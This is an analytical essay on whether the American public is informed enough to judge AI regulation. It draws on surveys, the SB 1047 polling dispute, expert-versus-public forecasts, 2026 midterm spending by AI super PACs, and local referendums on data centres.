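Caplan's controls weaken the charge that economists are biased but cannot rule it out. Household income was recorded in nine steps, the highest being $100,000 or more. Economists averaged 8.45, so the scale could barely distinguish a comfortable professor from a very rich consultant. Respondents rated their own ideology in five steps from very liberal to very conservative. An economist might answer "liberal" because of views on abortion, yet have trusted markets more than other liberals did before taking any economics courses. If such people are more likely to choose economics, part of the gap between economists and the public reflects who enters the profession rather than what they learn there.

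Caplan's best reply is that ordinary education affects opinion in a similar way to economic training. The two moved opinion in the same direction on 19 of the 37 questions and in opposite directions on only two. He concedes that defeating the main accusations against economists makes them more likely to be right but does not prove that they are.

Caplan also cites a study by Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic in which education made members of the public think more like toxicologists. The study also found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals safer than academic toxicologists did. A comparison of AI researchers with the public would likewise have to separate the effects of knowledge from those of employment.

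Controlling for too many variables can also distort the result. Ahlstrom-Vij left party allegiance out of the main models because learning where the parties stand may change which one a person supports. If so, controlling for party allegiance would hide part of the effect of knowledge. Leaving it out made almost no difference to the results.

Even perfect controls for income and ideology would not show that political knowledge changes people's opinions. People who follow politics may be more curious or more patient than those who don't, and these traits might explain their opinions. Sekhon therefore followed the same voters over time in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, matching people who became better informed during a campaign with similar people who did not. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but the difference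 had vanished by election day in November. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference persisted.

Sekhon's American result casts doubt on simulations in which knowledge changes votes, but it bears less on Caplan's and Althaus's findings, which concern opinions about policy. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis 2003) examined such opinions by comparing the statistical method with a deliberative poll of the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion in several policy areas. This is better evidence of cause than a single survey, because people in a deliberative poll receive information.

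Sekhon adds that we cannot learn from any data who would have won an election if everyone had been informed, because parties, advertisers and the media would all have behaved differently. The same applies to AI policy, since companies would be unlikely to run the same advertisements if the public understood their safety tests.

### Cues from people who know more

Sekhon attributes the American result to campaigns, which give inattentive voters enough cues to vote like attentive ones. A cue is a simple fact, such as a party label or an endorsement, that stands in for detailed knowledge. In the best-known example, Arthur Lupia surveyed California voters as they left the polls in 1988, when the ballot included five rival measures on insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters.

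The Californians only had to know what the industry stood to gain, whether or not they trusted it, and many could then vote the other way. An AI company's support for a safety bill is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the bill is sensible or that it would burden smaller rivals.

Somin thinks political scientists expect too much of cues. Voters may learn from a party label what a candidate would do, but not whether it would work. Activists are usually more extreme than the people who follow them, and they gain status when the public takes their issue seriously, so they have reason to exaggerate. Voters who suspect this still don't know how much to discount activists' claims. Parties can also agree to keep an issue out of politics, as the main American parties did with slavery for about 25 years.

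Sekhon partly answers this by showing that inattentive Americans make the same choices as attentive ones. But he stresses that both groups can be wrong, and cues spread experts' mistakes as efficiently as their knowledge. The contrast with Mexico also suggests that cues depend on established parties and interest groups whose positions people already know. On a subject as new as frontier AI, even American voters may be closer to the Mexican case.

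Good cues also make ignorance harder to measure. Ahlstrom-Vij found that the gap between actual and informed opinion on immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws shrank between 2004 and 2016, and took this as some evidence that facts had come to matter less. But the gap would also shrink if uninformed people became better at copying informed ones.

### The case for cognitive diversity

Hélène Landemore makes a more ambitious defence of the crowd in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*. She argues that a large and varied group can outperform a small group of more able people because its members approach problems in different ways. Nobody knows in advance which approach a political problem will need, so in her view it is safest to include everyone.

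She relies on a 2004 paper in which Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem solvers looking for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each solver could look ahead by three fixed distances, such as 2, 7 and 11 places, and stopped when none of the three led to a higher number. The next solver continued from that spot. Ten solvers chosen at random did slightly better together than the ten who scored highest individually, because the top scorers used similar distances and got stuck in the same places.

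Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a random group drawn from a large enough pool of problem solvers will almost certainly beat a group of the best individual solvers. One assumption is that whenever a solution falls short of the best one, somebody in the pool can improve it.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that these assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. If somebody can always improve a solution, a large enough random group cannot get stuck, while the theorem's "best" group becomes copies of a single solver. Patrick Grim and colleagues later showed that the most able solvers do better when good solutions lie close together, as they often do in fields where expertise exists. The theorem's solvers also agree about what counts as an improvement, whereas citizens who disagree about how much risk to accept from AI do not. The solvers build on one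 another's work too, which people can do in a discussion but not when they vote.

For voting and polling, Landemore uses another of Page's results. When a group estimates a number, the squared error of its average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose a safety test will take 20 days and three people guess 10, 20 and 36. Their average squared error is 118.7 and the variance is 114.7, so the squared error of their average guess, 22 days, is only 4.

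If every guess were 20 days higher, the group would be just as diverse, but its average would be 42 days and its squared error 484. Diversity helps when people err in different directions, which a wide range of guesses does not guarantee. Landemore expects people who see a problem differently to make different mistakes, and points out that experts with the same training may share a blind spot. This is a fair reply to Caplan, whose method treats disagreement with economists as a sign of error. If AI researchers shared a blind spot, comparing the public's views with theirs would count the resulting disagreement as the public's mistake.

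## What the public knows and wants on AI

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). The share who had heard a lot was 48%, up from 26% in 2022. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*.

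Far fewer people know how a chatbot works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults some factual questions, and Punya Mishra analyses the answers in the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

| Question | Correct answer | Share who chose it | Most popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a chatbot do? | It writes and answers questions with text | 86% | It plays video games, or controls robots (5% each) |
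| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote rules for it (33%) |
| What is it doing when it responds? | Guessing which words should come next | 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up | 51% | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

Using chatbots seems to teach people little about them, since regular users were no better than anyone else at saying what a chatbot does when it responds. Believing that it looks up answers in a database is somewhat understandable, because many chatbots can search the web, but people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts are likely to trust it too much. In an April 2026 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, only 34% knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", and only 41% of daily users did.

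Knowing how chatbots work would not help a citizen much in judging a bill. A person could answer all these questions correctly and not know what a safety test measures, who would run it or which companies would have to pass it. Pew Research Center came closer to policy in *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 adults which country is more advanced in developing AI. China was chosen by 36% and the United States by 12%, while 18% thought the two were level and 33% were not sure. The question is imprecise, because a country might lead in robots and trail in chatbots. But American companies make the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The mistake could influence policy, since President Trump opposes a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage.

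### Speed and regulation

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a February survey, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that in an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". People who would have told Pew they were unsure may have picked one of the last two answers. The two pollsters' similar results, seven months apart, suggest that the majority is real. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

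Most people also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Of these, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, while only 8% said "too much". More respondents expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years (42%) than to help it (17%). Even among those who expected a very positive impact, 43% wanted more regulation. That figure is rough, because the group contained only about 90 people, but it suggests that people can want rules without disliking the technology.

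Respondents who answered "too little" were dissatisfied with the government, but they did not say what it should do. They could answer without knowing what it had already done, and 22% of Annenberg's sample had heard less than "a moderate amount" about AI. The survey also took place before the administration began approving models in August. The rules are still private, so even a diligent citizen would struggle to say whether they go far enough.

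The public wants more regulation of AI, but most people distrust the government to do it. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. A person can consistently want more regulation and distrust the government, just as they can want more police and think the current ones incompetent. But party loyalty clearly affects the answers. Between 2024, when a Democrat was president, and 2026, distrust of the government on AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Few of these people can have been reacting to the details of AI policy.

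Some poll questions are too easy to reveal much about what people want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) leads with the AP-NORC finding that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Hardly anyone would prefer AI to escape human control, and the question didn't mention any downside to preventing it. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These answers roughly rank people's priorities, but they don't show how much innovation people would give up for safety.

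The public's mood on AI is less clear than its views on speed. McClain and Park report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) that 52% of respondents to Pew's June survey were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited. Three months earlier, a survey by Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, found that 40% were excited, 23% were concerned and 35% were both. The samples may differ, since nearly two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI every week, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), whereas about half of American adults told Pew that they never use chatbots. Pew's phrase "in daily life" may also have made people think of their jobs and children rather than new medicines.

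### The polls on California's SB 1047

Wording matters even more when a poll is about a particular bill. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue developers who ignored their plans and caused serious harm. Supporters and opponents both published polls to show that voters agreed with them.

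In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, found 59% support for SB 1047 (AIPI, *SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll of 1,005 likely voters that found only 28% support (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). After complaints about both kinds of poll, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. AIPI reported this September survey of 1,018 likely voters in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

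| Poll | What the question told voters about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | Companies must test advanced AI for safety and are liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions | 59% | 20% |
| Promoted by the Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 | A new agency could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
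| AIPI and Dean Ball, September 2024 | Developers of large models must adopt safety protocols and audits, and the attorney general can sue them | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's question was badly misleading. The bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, as The American Prospect pointed out, so it did not cover small startups. The question included an argument against the bill but none in favour, and it came straight after another question suggesting that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill. Even with this framing, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill, and a quarter stayed neutral.

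AIPI's July question was more balanced. It included warnings of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also the opponents' argument, in AIPI's words, that supporters were "fear mongering" and would push companies out of the state. The joint poll's 62% falls within the 59% to 70% range of AIPI's own three surveys. Ball had every reason to remove a slant in favour of the bill, so this is good evidence that AIPI's wording alone did not produce the majority. The highest figure, 77%, came from a poll that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, commissioned in May.

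Support was softer than the headline figure suggests, though. When the joint poll then set out both sides' arguments at greater length, 54% of voters agreed more with the supporters. When it listed prominent people and organisations on each side, 48% agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the critics. These questions asked which side people agreed with rather than whether they backed the bill, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But some voters were apparently less sure after seeing a list with Elon Musk and the *Los Angeles Times* on one side and Nancy Pelosi on the other.

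Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster had just told them. We would expect a gap like the 34 points between the Chamber's poll and the joint one if most people generally favor safety rules but rely on others to tell them whether a particular bill fits that preference. In a referendum campaign, they would have heard the Chamber's description many times.

### Answers after a briefing

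The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to solve this problem by informing people before asking for their opinion. In what it calls a policymaking simulation, respondents read a briefing online, rate strongly worded arguments for and against each proposal, and then make a recommendation. Experts on both sides check that the text is accurate and includes their best arguments. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, respondents don't discuss the issue with each other. The 2025 simulation took them about 20 minutes.

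Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the first simulation on AI, run with 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* reports a second, run with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. One proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test by the government or an approved third party before being used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Respondents read arguments that AI could harm millions of people in unforeseen ways and that governments already test drugs in advance. They also read counterarguments that testing would raise prices, delay useful products and let federal officials build their own political bias into AI.

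In 2025, 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The first argument in favour convinced 83% of respondents and the first argument against convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. Most people seem to have accepted that regulation has drawbacks and wanted it anyway, though some may find any well-written argument persuasive.

The programme later asked short versions of the same questions in dozens of closely contested states and districts, apparently without the full briefing and arguments. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026) gives results for 500 adults in one Colorado district. The table compares them with the simulation results.

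| Proposal | Simulation, 2024 | Simulation, 2025 | Short question, Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test new programs that make important decisions | 81% | 79% | 79% |
| Let the government audit programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 69% |
| Create a federal agency for AI | Over 70% | Not asked | 80% |
| Regulate large-scale AI internationally | About 75% | Not asked | 78% |

The briefing seems to make little difference. Support was nine points lower for audits in Colorado and somewhat higher for a federal agency, but the Colorado sample has a margin of error of six points, and one district may not resemble the country. The comparison is also weaker because the programme chose its short questions from proposals that had won majorities in both parties in earlier surveys, so it had already screened out those that informed people rejected. It also did not ask the same people before and after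 the briefing, which would have shown whether individuals changed their minds.

Most of these proposals concern software that sorts loan or job applications, which is very different from a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon. The proposal closest to frontier AI is the international agency in the 2024 simulation, which would have had intrusive powers to monitor large projects. Three-quarters of respondents supported it after reading that some experts feared losing control of AI and that others thought the fear exaggerated. That support is strikingly high, but respondents didn't have to give up anything to express it.

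### Where the public and experts disagree

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (The Next Web, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* contains a newer comparison, based on answers given to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in April and May 2026. The panel regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

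| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the United States over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median year by which AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

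The panel's public is much more optimistic than Pew's, probably in part because it is mostly unusually engaged people who had taken part in earlier research. Pew also let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, which 31% did in February. The true gap between experts and the public could therefore be wider than the table shows.

Ignorance, or at least inattention, is a good explanation for the last row. The public was far behind the other groups in judging how fast AI was improving. Its median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was three hours. Anthropic's Mythos model passed that mark on May 8, before the survey closed. By December, AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the experts had probably been too cautious as well.

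Self-interest may explain some of the experts' optimism about AI's overall effect, but superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy and have no general stake in the industry, were even more optimistic. The experts were also slightly more pessimistic than the public about relationships, which is unlikely if they were promoting a product. Differences in values or circumstances could explain much of the gap between experts and the public. Someone who expects both better medicines and fewer jobs has to decide which matters more, and an economist with tenure may decide differently from a call-centre worker. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

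Experts and the public disagree on economic policy even when they expect much the same future. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, with 69 economists and 401 members of the public taking part, according to beSpacific's summary. The median member of every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and economic growth of about 2.5% a year. Only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee and 37.4% a universal basic income, while the public favoured both. The public may care more about security than efficiency, or it may misjudge what a job guarantee would do, which Caplan would call make-work bias. Ignorance about AI can hardly explain the disagreement, since the groups' forecasts were so similar.

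None of these comparisons settles whether the public is wrong about AI safety. To find out, researchers would have to ask both the public and experts outside the industry whether the government should license frontier models or delay their release, then adjust for differences in background, as Caplan did.

### Which way the errors lean

The public makes systematic mistakes about AI. It underestimates how fast AI is improving, and far more people wrongly believe China leads in AI than correctly believe the United States does. But these mistakes are a poor explanation for the demand for regulation. A person who expects slow progress has less reason to want urgent safety rules, and one who thinks China is winning has more reason to oppose a slowdown. Correcting both errors could well make people more cautious.

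The few studies that relate knowledge to opinion find more support for regulating AI among people who know more or have more education. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans who scored well on its knowledge questions called more strongly for regulation. Low scorers, people who merely claimed to know a lot, and people who worked in the technology industry were less supportive and more willing to rely on the companies. In the Maryland simulation of 2025, support for testing AI programs before use rose from 75% among people with a high-school education or less to 93% among those with postgraduate degrees. Neither result proves that knowledge changes minds. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in its finding, and highly educated people also tend to be richer, and richer people were more likely to support testing.

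The surveys show that the public makes systematic errors of fact about AI, but they do not establish a systematic bias for or against safety rules. The best evidence that the public is too cautious is its pessimism about AI's overall effect, which superforecasters do not share and which resembles the pessimism Caplan found about the economy. But nobody yet knows whether AI will turn out well over the next 20 years, and many of the optimists Annenberg surveyed still wanted safety tests. If anything, the surveys suggest that a better-informed public would want at least as much regulation as the public wants now.

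## What elections and referendums have done about AI

Polls suggest that most Americans want stricter rules for AI. An election can turn that wish into policy only if voters care about AI more than about the other issues that divide the candidates, know what each candidate has done about it, and vote accordingly.

Each of these steps can fail. Voters cannot notice unpublished policies, such as the Trump administration's rules for frontier models. Someone who dislikes those rules may care more about rent, and has only one vote to express both opinions. Someone who cares most about AI may find that both candidates promise safety, or may blame a governor for a law that only Congress could pass. A voter who gets all of this right might have chosen the same candidate anyway.

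Suppose half of all voters notice an AI safety bill, a tenth of those care enough to base their vote on it, half of those know which candidate supported it, and a fifth of those would otherwise have voted for the opponent. Only 0.5% of voters (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2) then change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by one percentage point, which would change the result only in a close race.

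### How much voters cared in November 2026

Democrats won control of both the House of Representatives and the Senate in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Voters encountered AI mainly through the issue of data centres, the huge buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that political advertisers spent $311 million on ads that mentioned AI data centres, in 137 races across 42 states, and that Democrats paid for three-quarters of them.

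It is harder to say whether they cared much, because poll results varied widely with the question asked. Most of the results in the table come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The October poll is in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the poll by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, is in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

| Poll | What it asked voters | Result |
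|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were in their vote for Congress | Crucial 23%, major 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor AI data centres were | Crucial, about 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | "A lot" or "some", 57% |
| TrueDot, the other half | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all | Yes, 33% |
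| TrueDot | The most important issue in their vote | Data centres, 3% |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres, 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI, 1% |

The NBC exit poll's total of 56% is low compared with the 90% who called government corruption a crucial or major factor and the 89% who said the same of the cost of living. TrueDot's experiment suggests that asking how much an issue mattered also inflates the figures. It randomly split its 1,952 registered voters in half, so the 24-point gap between the halves must come almost entirely from the wording. People asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered somewhat, but many will say it didn't matter if the pollster offers that answer first. OpenAI paid for TrueDot's poll and would probably like the issue to look small, but NBC's October poll produced the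 same 3%.

None of these questions distinguished the safety of AI models from data centres or AI in general, so a voter afraid of engineered viruses would have given the same answer as one annoyed by noise from a data centre.

Voters who didn't base their vote on AI still wanted something done about it. Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician could reasonably conclude that regulating AI would be popular and that doing nothing would lose very few votes.

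### Whether AI changed any votes

Many commentators think that voter anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026) makes this claim in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, as does Talking Points Memo in the title of *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Reason argues that voters punished President Trump's party because he was almost the only national politician to praise data centres.

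The evidence for this is mostly correlational. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But so did most voters who were unhappy about nearly any other issue. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that Democrats had the advantage on almost every issue in the NBC exit polls. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so party loyalty outweighed the issue for most of these opponents.

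Climate Power, a campaign group that favours clean energy, has evidence that seems better because it compares two dates. Its pollster found that neither party had an edge on data centres in August, but that by election day Democrats led on the issue by 21 points among voters in battleground districts. The advertisements may have worked, or people who had decided to vote Democratic for other reasons may have come to trust the party on data centres too.

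Ohio's Senate race is the favourite example. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, ran advertisements calling his opponent Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. Data centres would explain that whole margin only if they made 2.5% of Ohio's voters switch from Husted to Brown. Only 3% of voters nationally called data centres their most important issue, and some of those would have voted Democratic anyway. The share was probably higher in Ohio, which held 21 local votes on data centres, and people can switch over an issue that isn't their main one. Data centres may therefore have helped Brown, but they are unlikely to have won him the seat.

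Reason concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Something like this may have happened in Texas, where the Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had himself grown more sceptical of data centres before the election. Democrats in difficult races may also have been the most likely to advertise on the issue. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same voters through a campaign, or show the advertisements to a randomly chosen group and compare its votes with everyone else's.

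### What the AI committees bought

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a related non-profit, on the condition that none of the money is spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy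 the Midterms*).

The table lists some of the races where these groups spent the most or spent against each other. The last three come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | What the committees spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
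| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: up to $4.8 million for the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican, Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican, Rhett Marques, in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |

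More than a quarter of all the money went into the New York primary. Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost, even though Public First outspent Leading the Future almost two to one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so a voter who cared only about that issue would have had trouble choosing between them.

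After that, the industry became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending on safe seats makes any claimed success rate nearly meaningless. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

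The defeats are just as hard to interpret. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, but 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", which may have hurt her, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups spent far less. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results fit that opinion, but they would look much the same if the money had neither helped nor hurt.

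### Referendums on data centres

In a referendum, voters decide on a policy directly, so they do not have to rank it against other issues or work out which politician is responsible for it. Americans have not voted in referendums on the safety of AI models, but in 2026 they voted in dozens on data centres.

*Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that the first of these votes took place in April in Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee with a data centre project that President Trump supported. A group of residents proposed requiring voters' approval for large tax incremental districts, where future growth in property tax pays for development. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the threshold is $10 million and the measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66% in favour. The rule restricts future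 projects.

Monterey Park, a city in Southern California, went further in June, when its voters banned data centres by 10,321 to 1,362, or 88%. Only another public vote can lift the ban. The dispute began with a plan for a 50-megawatt data centre that would have brought the city about $5 million a year in tax. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that the ballot measure's stated aim was to protect air quality, drinking water, public health, and electricity and water rates.

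In November, supporters of restrictions on data centres won 40 of 41 local votes, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 in favour of them. Alex Lundry, who ran an online tracker of the results, counted 46 wins out of 47, partly because his list includes more votes in Maine. Supporters of restrictions took 73% of roughly 260,000 ballots. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning of farmland for a data centre, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

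Lundry's averages show that the type of measure made a large difference.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

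The one remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for tax breaks and passed with 87% of the vote. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a procedural rule requiring an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the average for procedural measures rises to 57%, still far below the other averages.

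Five small-town votes are weak evidence, but the pattern matters for AI safety because most safety laws require procedures, such as a test, an audit or a report, and rarely forbid anything a voter could picture. In surveys, about four in five Americans support testing AI programs before use, but an opponent in a real campaign would try to make people see such a test as paperwork.

### Why local costs moved voters

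A local referendum gives each voter more influence, but not enough to justify much study. Suppose a household expects a data centre to add $2,000 to its electricity bills over ten years, the vote is close, and 4,000 people take part. The chance of casting the deciding vote is then roughly 1 in 4,000. If study has a 10% chance of correcting the household's vote, it is worth $2,000 × 0.1 ÷ 4,000, or five cents. That is about 3,000 times the return for the average presidential voter with $10,000 at stake, but still too little to justify reading a planning application. Most of these votes were not close, so the return was even lower.

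A better explanation is that voters got the information without effort. People in Wilmington could drive past the land, and they already knew what they paid for electricity. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also lists noise and the amount of land. Lundry attributes the landslides to voters who were angry about the cost of living and could vote against a data centre but not against grocery prices.

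Opposition also rose the closer the data centres were to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Someone who objected mainly to AI itself would have little reason to care where the data centres were.

Still, the votes were about more than bills. In TrueDot's survey, 15% chose harms from AI as their main worry. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the event Mills reports on, thought broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, though he warned against dismissing their practical objections as irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. For some of them, a zoning measure may have been the only question about AI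 ever on their ballot.

Blocking a data centre was a poor way to make models safer. A company that cannot build in Monterey Park can train the same model somewhere else, run the same tests and make the same decision about when to release it. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power might slow the whole industry, but dozens of mostly small communities are far too few. The rules that politicians have promised in response are also about electricity. At least 14 Democratic governors have adopted or proposed requirements for data centres to use clean energy and cover their own costs. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took hard-line positions on data centres. Such laws could lower electricity bills without changing whether a model would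 help someone plan a cyberattack.

### Relief and prevention

Voters can see that a building has been blocked, but they can't see an AI accident that was prevented. The closest evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra combined US records of disasters, government spending and election returns. They examined how the vote for the president's party varied across counties with spending on relief, which helps people after a disaster, and on preparedness, which reduces damage from future ones.

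Voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. They conclude that governments spend too little on preparedness because voters give them no reason to spend more.

The first result is harder to interpret because governments do not hand out relief at random. Relief goes where disasters strike, and a president may send more of it to places that already favor the president's party. Looking at changes in a county's vote, as well as its level, helps account for this favoritism. Researchers also disagree about what such results reveal about voters. *Learning about voter rationality* shows that even rational voters may change their votes after an event that politicians could not control, because they learn something from it about the people in office.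 After a flood, voters can watch an administration deliver aid, but they learn very little from a stronger levee in a dry year. On this view, voters may reward relief because it is the only part of the work they can judge. That makes them less foolish, but politicians still have a bad incentive to favor relief over prevention.

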